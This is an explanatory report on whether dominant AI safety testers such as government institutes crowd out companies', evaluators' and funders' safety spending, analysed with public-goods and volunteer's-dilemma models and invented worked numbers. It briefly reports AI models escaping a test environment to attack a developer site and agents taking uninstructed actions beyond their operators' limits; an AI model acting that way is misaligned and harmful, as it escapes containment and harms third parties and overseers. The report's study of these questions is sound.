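# Does a dominant provider of AI safety testing reduce other parties' safety investment?

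## What is being asked, and who tests AI systems for safety today?

AI safety testing means checking an AI system for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards, ideally before the public can use it. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models test their own products. Governments joined them in 2023, when a summit at Bletchley Park in England led to a British testing institute and an executive order in Washington created an American one. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST announced, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, that the developers Anthropic and OpenAI would give the American institute access to their major new models before and after release. More agreements followed in both countries. As of late 2026, a few government institutes and a few large companies do much of the testing of frontier models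 and much of the response when one causes harm. The question is whether their work leads other companies, researchers and funders to do less of their own.

### One company's choice

Suppose a mid-sized company has trained a model that is highly capable in biology. Its managers can hire a team of, say, five biologists and engineers to find out whether the model would help someone make a weapon. They know that a government institute will test the model anyway, with access to classified knowledge the company lacks. Should they still hire the team?

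There is a case for leaving safety testing to the British institute. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before the release, according to Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank. A finance director could take this as proof that the institute does the job well, but a head of security could take it as a warning, because OpenAI has its own safety staff and outsiders still found these vulnerabilities. A model from a company with no such staff might have more of them, and the company might have nobody able to fix them.

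The institute's test is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Incident response is the work of detecting, containing, investigating and repairing harm after a system has failed or somebody has misused it, as when OpenAI's cybersecurity models escaped a test environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a party spends on finding, preventing or repairing harm from AI systems. A dominant provider is a government body or leading developer that supplies so much of the testing or incident response that others take its work into account when deciding how much to do themselves.

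Some of what an institute produces is a public good, meaning that everyone can use it at once and nobody can easily keep it from others. Examples include a published description of a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, and Inspect, the free testing software that the British institute maintains. A confidential warning to one developer also makes the public safer, but it is closer to free consultancy because rival developers learn nothing from it. A rival may still cut its own testing if it expects the same help with its own model.

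Crowding out is a fall in others' contributions caused by one provider's contribution, and crowding in is a rise caused the same way. Suppose the company planned to grow its safety staff from ten people to twenty, but stopped at fourteen because it heard about the institute's tests. The institute has crowded out six people, even though the staff grew. If the company instead closed its whole team because its investors pulled out, that would not be crowding out, even if it happened just after the tests. The institute can also crowd in safety work. Free software makes an in-house team cheaper to run, and a list of a dozen vulnerabilities is a good reason to hire someone to fix them.

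How much the managers rely on the institute depends on how reliable they think it is, which may differ from how reliable it is. Actual reliability is the probability that the provider finds or contains a given danger, and perceived reliability is other parties' estimate of that probability. For an evaluation, actual reliability is the chance that the institute tests the model in time multiplied by the chance that the test exposes the flaw. If the institute tests three in four models of this kind in time and its tests catch the flaw eight times in ten, actual reliability is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. Managers who have read only about tests that took place will tend to overlook the models that weren't tested in time and estimate reliability at 80%.

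A British minister told Parliament in February 2025 that the institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The pre-release agreements that CEPA lists are with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A smaller company could take the minister's statement as a promise of testing and never be tested.

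### Who might cut back, and on what

Rival developers are the most obvious parties that might invest less in safety, since testing costs them money and delays their releases. A third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests AI systems and is neither their developer nor a government body, could lose clients or its best staff to a free public service. The British institute has already drawn staff from Google DeepMind and other leading labs, and a small evaluator has fewer people to spare. Academic researchers might abandon a topic once an institute with better access starts working on it, though they might equally take it up because the institute pays them to. Its grants to outside teams come to more than £15 million. Charitable foundations and other funders look for gaps, so they might give less if a well-staffed government body seems to have filled one.

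The four groups need not respond in the same way. An institute could crowd in academics with its grants but crowd out the foundation that used to support them, so the academics' budgets might barely change.

It also matters which kind of safety spending falls. Suppose the company drops its plan for a biology team and spends the same money on testing whether its model can break into computer networks. Its total safety investment stays the same, but it spends less on the kind of tests the institute runs and more on other tests. A sensible planner would probably want that. But the managers could also keep the money. Or they could treat the institute's involvement as evidence that the model is safe in general and cut the network tests as well, although the institute may have looked only at biology. Figures for total spending would not show the switch from biology to networks, and most companies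 do not publish anything more detailed.

### The providers in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says it has £66 million in funding each financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, and developers let it test leading models before release. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, by CEPA's count, but cannot impose decisions on companies or the government. On 24 October 2026, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, announced an additional £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The annual increase depends on how long the money has to last; over three years, it would be £40 million.

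The same Budget package created the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money. Its first tasks are early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). They do not include testing companies' models. The company in the example could easily take the lab's name to mean that somebody else is now handling AI and biology, and a manager might cancel its biology team in the mistaken belief that the lab offers such testing.

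The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a recent executive order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre has very good access to developers' models. When it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated their older agreements. Developers participate voluntarily.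 Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the centre also lacked permanent legal standing at that point, because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it.

The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News. It has no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress asked why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials there.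 Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others think the move might bring the centre more prominence and money.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to run their own evaluations, so a company that sells such a model in the EU cannot lawfully leave the biology question to the Commission.

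The leading developers see their models first and largely decide who sees them next. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only non-American body to which it gave access. Developers also handle most incident response themselves, with the government offering guidance and a place to report incidents rather than hands-on help. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls them the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of such agents. The practices focus on agents that take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach their operator's limits. The agencies want operators to be able to contain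 and shut down such an agent, to preserve the evidence, and to share the details voluntarily with CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

METR, a research institute in Berkeley, and Apollo Research, a London start-up, are the best-known third-party evaluators. CEPA describes METR as specialising in whether models can copy themselves and operate on their own, and Apollo in whether models deceive their users. Neither has any legal power, and developers can refuse to show them a model, but they offer a different set of questions. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the British institute, doubts that any single third-party evaluator could set global standards.

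### Dominant in what?

Governments do not dominate safety funding. Developers seldom publish what they spend on safety, so their budgets can't be compared directly with public ones, but the new British laboratory gives a sense of scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it, as a side project, up to £200 million between them, mostly in computing and in credits for using their models. That is about three years of the AI Security Institute's present funding. OpenAI's £100 million alone would cover CAISI's allocation for roughly twelve years, based on the Associated Press's ratio. The comparison overstates the companies' contribution, since a credit costs its issuer less than its face value, and none of the money is for model testing.

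Access looks better for the institutes. They can examine unreleased models, and the American institute can examine models without their safeguards. Hardly any academic group could hope for such access. But the British and American institutes depend on developers' agreement, which developers can withdraw. Legal authority belongs mainly to the EU.

A government's strongest claim to a role in testing is its expertise, at least in some fields. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, a public conversation in July 2024, Gregory Allen of the think tank asked Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, why the government needed its own testers if companies already had good commercial reasons to be safe. She answered partly that the stakes were high and that labs and non-profits were each producing their own standards. The part of her answer that bears on dominance was that the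 government could draw on its defence and intelligence agencies for cyberattacks, and on its health, energy and homeland security departments for biological risks. A private company cannot buy most of that expertise. Governments have no comparable secret knowledge about how to test whether a model deceives its users, and Apollo may well know as much about that as any ministry.

Government institutes therefore come close to dominating AI safety tests that need classified knowledge, above all for biological, chemical and cyber risks, but not most other tests. A provider is dominant when others adjust to it, so its size is a poor guide to its influence. People can adjust even to a body with $10 million and no director if they believe it is handling the testing adequately. CAISI's official position encourages that belief, because the Commerce Secretary has made it industry's main point of contact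 in the US government for testing commercial AI systems.

### When doing less is a saving, and when it is a loss

A fall in other parties' safety investment often need not be bad, because some of the lost work would have repeated tests done elsewhere. The UK, the EU and eight other governments founded an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes too. CEPA's contributor worries about overlapping tests and competing standards. If six institutes put the same questions to the same model, the sixth set of answers adds very little, and the sixth institute's staff could have tested something else. The same is true of a company that would only repeat an institute's tests.

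Whether the cut does damage depends on what the abandoned test would have caught. Suppose the institute does test the company's model, and finds a given flaw eight times in ten. An in-house team that reruns the institute's tests will mostly miss what the institute missed, so the chance that the flaw reaches the public stays near 20% with or without the team. But if the team uses different methods and assumptions and catches half of what the institute misses, the chance falls to 10%, and cancelling the team doubles the risk. A budget would not show this difference if both teams had five people on the same salaries.

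Even an exact repetition of a test has some value when different people do it, because it guards against sloppy work and dishonest reporting. Governments began testing partly because they did not want to rely on companies' own claims. The public loses more when an outside tester drops a test than when the company does. If a company drops a test that a competent institute will run, the public still has the more independent result, but if an institute or third-party evaluator drops one because the company says it has already run it, the public has only the company's word.

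The other danger is a single point of failure. If the company had cancelled its biology team in May 2026, on the day CAISI announced its new agreements, it would have been relying on the centre's tests through a period of upheaval. The centre's director, who had just taken over from a predecessor who lasted four days, resigned within months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and then kept it from the public. The centre's tests may be as good as ever, but it is hard to tell from outside, and if they have got worse, a company that has let its specialists go cannot hire a new team in a week.

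The company's best choice is probably between five people and none. It can skip the standard biology questions if it has confirmed that the institute will run them before release. It should be slower to give up tests that the institute does not run. It also needs at least one or two people who can read the institute's findings, judge whether they make sense for this model, and fix the problems. OpenAI was able to fix the dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 before release because it had staff who knew how.

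## When does one party's safety work replace another's?

Economists developed much of the theory of crowding out by thinking about charity. The simplest version starts with a donor who cares how much money a charity has but not who gave it. If somebody else gives the charity £100, this donor can give £100 less and the charity will still be as well funded as the donor wanted. Similarly, a company that wants AI models tested, and doesn't mind by whom, can do less testing when a government institute starts doing it. How far the theory applies to AI safety depends on whether companies think like that donor and whether one party can do the work for another.

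### When crowding out is complete

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, modeled people who divide their incomes between private purchases and voluntary gifts to one public good. If some income moves from one giver to another, the person who gained gives more and the person who lost gives less. Warr proved that these changes cancel exactly, even if the givers have different tastes and one would normally give a larger share of any extra income.

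A tax that pays for the public good works like such a transfer, because it takes money from givers and spends it on what they were already funding. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed in *On the private provision of public goods* that government provision completely crowds out private gifts if the government raises the money through fixed taxes on the people who were giving. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list this first among the paper's results that startled economists at the time.

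Suppose two AI companies have £50 million and £40 million to spend, and each adds to a shared testing fund until the money it has left equals the total in the fund. The larger company gives £20 million and the smaller gives £10 million, so the fund holds £30 million and each company has £30 million left. The government then taxes each company £5 million and puts the £10 million into the fund. The companies cut their gifts to £15 million and £5 million. The fund still holds £30 million, and each company still has £30 million left.

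The cancellation stops once the tax takes more from a company than it was giving. If the government took £15 million from each, the smaller company could offset only £10 million of that by ending its gift, and the fund would rise to £32.5 million. The result also fails if the money comes from people who were not giving. The literature review in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) emphasises this point. Suppose ordinary taxpayers supply the government's £10 million instead of the two companies. The companies are now better off, and they spend part of the gain on the fund. Their combined gifts fall from £30 million to about £23.3 million, so the fund grows to about £33.3 million. The British and American institutes are closer to this case, since most of the taxpayers who fund them have never tested a model.

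A company that maximises expected profit would instead cut its own safety spending pound for pound, whoever paid for the institute, because it spends on safety only until the last pound brings in a pound of benefit, and having more cash does not change that point. This model probably better describes a large developer that can easily raise capital. A non-profit evaluator living on a fixed grant looks more like the companies in the example, which have to divide a limited sum between testing and everything else.

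Warr's proof also assumes that private givers pay for only one public good, and that either the government supplies any others or nobody does. It does not extend directly to givers who pay for several. AI safety is surely several public goods, because tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons and tests for deception protect against different things. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors have private information, such as their own costs, crowding out can be less than one for one, exactly one for one, or more.

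### When people value their own contribution

In a theory where donors care only about the total, the share of people who give anything shrinks to zero as the economy grows, as Andreoni (1988) showed in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*. But actual charities have many small donors. Bernheim (1986) likewise concluded that the assumption has untenable implications and that economists should look again at why people give.

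The best-known change to the model that predicts full crowding out is to add warm-glow giving. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) assumes that people gain something from the act of giving as well as from the total given. They might give because of social pressure, guilt, sympathy or a pleasant feeling about having helped. Such people don't see £100 from the government as a perfect replacement for £100 of their own, so crowding out is incomplete. Who has the money also matters in this model, because moving it from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises the total.

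A company presumably feels no warm glow, but it may still benefit privately from doing safety work itself. Its customers may trust it more, and engineers who care about safety may want to work there. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, points out that some safety measures also make AI systems more capable, which gives a developer a commercial reason to pay for them. The company gets none of these benefits from an institute's tests. The analogy suggests that developers will keep doing some safety work whatever the institute does, though they may favor work that customers notice over work that best protects the public.

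Legal duties may weaken this motive. Evren and Minardi (2011) model warm glow as depending on the freedom to be selfish, so people value having the selfish option even when they don't intend to take it. If companies are even somewhat similar, a developer that must run evaluations under the EU's AI Act will get little credit for running them, though it will still have to run them.

### Adding up, best shot and weakest link

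So far this report has treated contributions as adding up, like money in a fund. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to illustrate this case and two others. If a wall's strength depends on the total labour of its builders, their efforts add up (what economists call an additive good). If each builder is responsible for one stretch and the enemy climbs over the lowest, only the smallest effort counts (a weakest-link good). If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, only the largest effort counts (a best-shot good). Varian credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with working out in 1983 how voluntary provision differs among the three.

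An invented example shows how much the difference matters to a provider. Each party values total protection X at 10·ln(X), where ln is the natural logarithm, and pays 1 for each unit it supplies. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before. When the total is X, a small addition is worth 10/X per unit, so a party wants more protection as long as X is below 10.

If contributions add up, the parties together supply 10 units of safety work. A provider that supplies 4 leaves them supplying 6, so the total is still 10. A provider that supplies 10 replaces all of their work without making anyone safer, and only work beyond 10 raises the total. Ten is also far too little for the group. If there are five parties and a unit that protects one protects all five, they would together gain from increasing the total to 50, but none of them has a reason to invest for the benefit of the other four. Varian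 shows that adding more identical parties leaves the amount they supply unchanged, while the ideal amount keeps rising.

A company cuts its own safety work less when it also has private reasons to do it. Suppose a single company values its own contribution g at an additional 2·ln(g) because safety work impresses its customers. On its own it supplies 12 units. When a provider supplies 4, the company cuts its contribution by about 3.1 units, to 8.9, and total protection rises to about 12.9.

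The outcome is much worse in the best-shot case, where only the largest contribution counts. Without a provider, one party supplies 10 units and the rest supply nothing, though each would rather someone else did it, a problem known as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a provider supplies 4. In the additive case, a company could raise the total to 10 by supplying 6 more units, but in the best-shot case it has to supply all 10 itself. Doing so is worth 10·ln(10) − 10, or about 13.0, to the company. Relying on the provider costs it nothing and is worth 10·ln(4), or about 13.9. No other party therefore supplies anything, and protection falls from 10 to 4.

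Protection falls in this way for any provider level between about 3.7 and 10. Below 3.7, the provider's work is too poor to rely on, so one party still funds a level of 10 itself. The company that used to pay gains about 0.8 from the provider's arrival, while each of the others loses about 9.2. Varian treats best-shot and additive goods as equivalent because one party ends up doing all the work in both. They are not equivalent when a provider has already settled on a level that others cannot add to.

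Suppose instead that the smallest contribution counts and the provider is one of the links. With the provider at 4, nobody gains by supplying more than 4. If it rises to 6, the others can too. The extra 2 units cost each of them 2 and bring a benefit of about 4.1. They would follow the provider as far as 10. But they might also stay at 4, because no party gains by moving up alone. Varian considers the highest of these outcomes natural because everybody prefers it, and shows that it is the only outcome if parties move in turn and can see what the others did. But if one company values protection at only 5·ln(X), it will stop at 5, and so will the rest.

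The table shows total protection at four provider levels. For the weakest-link good, it assumes that the other parties match the provider as long as doing so is in their interest.

| Provider supplies | Additive | Best-shot | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |

Some experimental evidence supports this ranking. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in turn under all three rules. As the theory predicts, people free rode least when the smallest contribution counted and most when the largest did. The experiments do not show which rule applies to a particular piece of AI safety work.

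### Why the largest party does so much

Real developers and governments differ greatly in size and in what they stand to lose. In Varian's additive model, the party with the most to gain for each pound it spends supplies everything, and the others free ride. The effect is milder for the two companies with the testing fund, where the larger had only a quarter more money than the smaller but gave twice as much.

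Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser made the classic argument of this kind in 1966, about military alliances such as NATO. The largest ally has the most to protect, so it would buy a strong defence even if it stood alone. Smaller allies then have little reason to add much, and the largest pays a disproportionate share of the cost. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might act similarly on AI safety, because they have enough resources and enough at stake to fund it whether or not others do.

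A dominant provider's share of safety testing is weak evidence that it has reduced other parties' investment. The British institute may do most of the government testing in Europe because the British government gives testing a higher priority than its neighbours do, or has more people qualified to do it. Those neighbours might have done no more testing if the institute didn't exist.

The order in which parties decide can also matter. Suppose one developer values total protection X at 10·ln(X), a rival values it at 8·ln(X), and each unit costs 1. If they decide at the same time, the keener developer supplies 10 units and the rival supplies none. But if the keener developer first commits, publicly and irrevocably, to supplying nothing, the rival supplies 8. The keener developer gets those 8 units for free, but total protection falls by 2. Varian proves that for additive goods, deciding in turn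 never produces more reliability than deciding simultaneously and sometimes produces less. He advises having the party that gains less from reliability, relative to its costs, go first. Following this advice, a government would ask reluctant companies what they intend to do before announcing its own programme, which is roughly the reverse of what happened in 2023.

### Which kind of good is AI safety work?

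Nobody seems to have measured which rule governs which safety task, so classifying the tasks has to rest on argument. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, made an early attempt using the economist Scott Barrett's classification. It counted the technical problem of making a superintelligent system safe as a best-shot good, like deflecting an asteroid, because one successful country or coalition would be enough. It put a government's restraint from seizing the benefits of such a system for itself in a separate category, for goods that consist of countries not doing something, and no provider can supply that restraint for another party.

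Those categories are broad, and most day-to-day work at companies and institutes is more mixed. For example, once one tester has found a trick that gets past the safeguards of several companies' models and told the others, finding it again adds nothing, so discovering a particular vulnerability is a best-shot good. Searching for vulnerabilities in general looks more additive, at least when testers use different methods and so find different vulnerabilities.

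It is open to dispute whether the best-shot or the additive view is closer to the truth. If the best-shot view is right, an institute of middling skill could leave everyone worse off by persuading a better team to stop, whereas on the additive view the better team would carry on finding what the institute had missed. The answer may well lie in between. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described goods between the additive and weakest-link cases by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and weighting each rank separately. One could describe the search for vulnerabilities similarly, giving the best team the most weight and the others some. The search for novel attacks is probably more additive than routine checks against a list, where a second team is likely to repeat the first team's work.

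An institute can tell every developer about the same vulnerability, but each developer has to fix its own model, because one developer's repair does not protect another's users.

Publishing a test method seems to be the clearest best-shot case. Everybody can use the best available test for whether a model helps with biological weapons, and few people will bother with the second best. The risk is that an official but mediocre test becomes the standard and nobody pays to develop a better one. This risk is smaller if the institute publishes its code and lets others change it, as it can with free software such as Inspect. A company can then start at 4 and pay for the remaining 6, as in the additive case. The best-shot problem remains if the institute publishes a score without the method.

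A shared method can also crowd in work by making it cheaper. If a free tool halves the cost of a unit of protection in the example, the parties want 20 units instead of 10. They would still spend a total of 10, so someone looking only at their budgets would miss the improvement. Some people would object that test methods are not really best-shot goods, because comparing models requires everyone to use the same test, whether or not it is the best. Barrett has a separate category for such agreements, with standards for measuring time as an example. If so, a second, better method could do harm by splitting the field, and crowding it out would do little harm.

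Model weights are the numbers that a company's training run produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Protecting them is mostly a private good, since the owner loses a valuable asset if they are stolen. An institute cannot secure a company's weights by securing its own computers. But the public also benefits from protecting the weights of a dangerous model. A thief who wants a model that can plan cyberattacks will target the least secure company that has one, so this public benefit is a weakest-link good. Barrett's classification, which AI Impacts reproduces, also lists securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link good. For such goods, an institute's efforts should encourage other parties' efforts if they have any effect. If developers hand over unreleased weights for testing, the institute becomes one of the links, and companies have less reason to guard their own copies well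 if the institute's copy is easy to steal.

The weakest-link reading has limits. A company whose model is years behind the best adds little risk, because a thief would gain little from stealing that model. Advice on security also differs from security itself, because one excellent guide can serve every company. An institute might therefore crowd out other guides without affecting any company's own security measures.

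Monitoring one's own deployments means watching how people use a model after release and stopping those who misuse it. This is the hardest safety work for outsiders to take over, because the company holds the records of its users' conversations. An institute that spends more on testing before release still does not monitor users. Monitoring benefits the company itself, since misuse can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. It also benefits others, but that shared benefit is difficult to classify. If a banned fraudster moves to a less watchful rival, the least watchful company sets the level of protection. If the company that banned the fraudster also shares the fraudster's methods, it adds to what the others know.

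Monitoring is probably somewhere between a weakest-link good and an additive one, and closer to weakest-link for determined criminals than for casual ones. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run it on their own computers with no company watching. If the smallest effort alone set the level of protection, one such model would make everyone else's monitoring worthless against any misuse it could support. That seems too strong, because many people who misuse AI are opportunists who would give up if the convenient service turned them away, and the freely available model may be less capable than the monitored one.

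## What changes when the provider's reliability is visible and expected?

The worked examples assume that every party knows exactly how much protection the provider supplies, but real companies have to guess. Let r be the provider's actual reliability and p the reliability that other parties perceive. A company can only act on p, but whether a danger reaches the public depends on r.

Suppose protection against some danger is worth B to a company, which can secure it for certain by spending c. If the company does the work itself, it gains B − c. If it leaves the work to a provider that it believes will succeed with probability p, it expects to gain p·B. It therefore does the work when (1−p)·B is greater than c. If B is 100 and c is 10, it does the work as long as it believes the provider is less than 90% reliable. The decision depends on the provider's perceived reliability, not its actual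 reliability, so the company would stop doing the work if it believed that a provider that succeeds half the time was 95% reliable. An excellent provider would not affect the decision if the company had never heard of it.

### Waiting for someone else to act

When there are several companies, each also has to guess what the others will do. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a group in which one volunteer makes a sacrifice and everybody benefits. A player does better by staying out if somebody else volunteers, but by stepping in if nobody else does. Diekmann linked this result to what the psychologists Darley and Latané had called diffusion of responsibility in 1968.

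The usual solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which every player volunteers with the same probability and no player could gain by changing their own. Companies don't set their safety budgets at random, but the probability can instead represent what outsiders know about a company, for instance that about two in three firms like it would act.

*Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kwak, Lees and colleagues, 2020) gives the equilibrium for people deciding whether to help the injured out of a room. In the notation used here, N parties each abstain with probability q. A volunteer gets B − c. Someone who abstains gets B unless the other N−1 all abstain too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). The two choices are equally good when c = B·q^(N−1), so q = (c/B)^(1/(N−1)).

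With three companies, B = 100 and c = 10, q is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32. Each company volunteers 68% of the time, and all three abstain 3.2% of the time. Kwak and colleagues show that the chance of anyone helping falls toward 1 − c/B as the group grows, so with these values a very large group leaves the danger unattended almost 10% of the time.

### Adding a provider

The next calculation is this report's own and uses invented numbers. A provider now handles the danger with probability r, and the N other parties all believe that this probability is p. They decide at the same time, before anyone knows whether the provider has succeeded.

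Volunteering still brings B − c. A company that abstains now loses B only if the provider fails and the other N−1 companies all abstain, and it puts the probability of that at (1−p)·q^(N−1). It is indifferent between volunteering and abstaining when

c = B·(1−p)·q^(N−1).

Solving for q gives

q = [c/(B(1−p))]^(1/(N−1)).

If c is larger than B(1−p), this formula gives a number above 1. Volunteering is then never worth the cost, so everyone abstains and q is simply 1. The danger gets through when the provider fails and all N others abstain, which happens with probability

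(1−r)·q^N.

The table shows the results for three companies that judge the provider correctly, so that p = r.

| Provider's reliability | Chance that each company acts | Chance that all three abstain | Chance that protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 55% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 29% | 35% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 97% | 0% | 100% | 3% |

The risk triples from 3.2% as the provider improves from useless to 90% reliable. A company pays 10 for its own safety work only if that work is likely enough to make the difference. A better provider lowers that likelihood, so the companies cut back until it rises again to the level that justifies paying. With three companies, the cutback is large enough to raise the total risk. Beyond 90%, no company is still investing, so further improvements in the provider lower the risk with no offsetting cutback. The provider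 has to be more than about 96.8% reliable before the risk falls below the original 3.2%.

The companies do not lose by this, so they have no reason to complain about a mediocre provider. Each expects a net gain of 90 at every provider reliability up to 90%, because it saves in costs exactly what it loses in protection. Diekmann found something similar in the original game, where players in equilibrium expect no more than they could guarantee themselves. The people who lose are those who would suffer from the danger but have no safety team to cut, such as the users of the companies' products.

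The reliability a provider needs also depends on the number of companies. With only two, the risk without a provider is 1%, so the provider has to be more than 99% reliable to improve on it. With ten, the risk without a provider is 7.7%, so the provider has to be more than about 92.3% reliable. A provider therefore does the most damage where a few capable parties would otherwise have covered the danger nearly every time. This is a concern for frontier AI, where few organisations can run the harder tests.

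### When belief and reliability differ

Companies may also misjudge the provider. The next table uses the same three companies and shows the chance that protection fails.

| | Others believe it is 90% reliable | Others give it no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Actually 90% reliable | 10% | 0.3% |
| Actually 50% reliable | 50% | 1.6% |

The fewest dangers get through when the provider is reliable but companies don't count on it, because they work as hard as they would alone and the provider catches nine in ten of the dangers they miss. The worst case is when everyone trusts a poor provider. Half of all dangers then get through, compared with 3.2% when there is no provider.

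A good provider shouldn't always hide, because companies that don't know about it keep spending money on work it has made unnecessary. At 90% reliability, the companies are still better off not knowing, since the provider's hidden help is worth more to them than the savings from cutting back. Above about 93%, they would be better off knowing. At 99%, for example, each company would gain about 99 by trusting the provider and only about 93 by carrying on without knowing about it. The public would still prefer that the companies not know, because it gets the extra protection without paying for it.

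### How much depends on the assumptions

The rise in risk comes partly from the mixed equilibrium, in which nobody knows who will act. The game also has pure-strategy equilibria, in which one particular company always volunteers and the others never do. As long as p is below 90%, that company keeps volunteering and the risk is zero. Once p passes 90%, it stops, and the risk jumps to 1 − r. In these equilibria, the provider therefore increases risk only when it is good enough to make the volunteer stop but still imperfect.

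Which version fits better depends on whether there is an obvious volunteer. For a flaw in one company's model there usually is one, because the company that built the model can test and repair it most easily. A trick that works against everybody's models has no obvious volunteer, since any of a dozen teams could study it. Talking would help in such cases, as Diekmann concluded that players have a definite rational answer only when they can communicate freely. Still, Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, found that the mixed equilibrium can be better for the group than a pure one when volunteers lower each other's costs.

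The calculation also assumes that volunteers never fail. Suppose instead that a volunteer succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the provider. The results for the mixed equilibrium change little. The risk is 3.7% without a provider and 8.3% with one that is 80% reliable. In the pure equilibrium, however, the provider now looks much better. A lone volunteer leaves a risk of 10%, and nobody joins in because a second volunteer would bring a benefit of 9 at a cost of 10. A provider that is 50% reliable cuts the risk to 5%, and one that is 80% reliable cuts it to 2%. But at a perceived reliability of about 89%, the volunteer stops and the risk jumps from 1.1% to 11.1%.

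Assuming that testers fail independently is generous, because they read the same papers and often use the same tools. Suppose the provider is 80% reliable and a company's team would catch only 40% of the dangers the provider misses. If the team also finds everything the provider finds, it catches 88% of all dangers on its own. But the value it adds to the provider's testing is only 0.2 × 0.4 × 100, or 8, and it costs 10. A company that understands this closes the team, which leaves the risk at 20% instead of 12%. Correlated failures therefore make companies quicker to stop their own testing, but they also reduce what the public loses when that happens. A company that wrongly thinks its tests are independent will keep paying for work that adds little.

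The assumption of identical costs matters more than any of this. Suppose instead that each company's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, so the average is still 10, and that each company knows only its own cost. Only companies with low costs then test. The risk is 4.6% without a provider, 5.0% at a correctly perceived reliability of 50%, 4.7% at 80% and 3.9% at 90%. The steep rise almost disappears, and a provider needs to be only about 83% reliable to lower the risk. Companies no longer all stop testing at the same point, because those with low costs still find it worthwhile. In a related result, *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) reports that as a group grows, its chance of success can rise or fall, but welfare per person always increases.

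Overrating a provider remains dangerous even when companies' costs vary. A provider that is 50% reliable but seems 90% reliable leaves a risk of about 20%. This is less than half the figure for identical companies, but more than four times the risk with no provider. The warning about overrated providers is therefore more robust to cost differences than the warning about correctly rated ones.

How hard the flaw is to find may matter too. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) models voters who search for a fact and share it with their contacts if they find it. When voters have more contacts, each searches less. They become better informed about facts that people tend to find early in a search, but worse informed about facts that take a long search. The same equations can describe a provider that shares its findings and whose reliability everyone knows. This extension is an inference,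 since the paper concerns voters, but it suggests that a dominant provider could leave the public better protected against flaws that are easy to find and more exposed to flaws that are hard to find.

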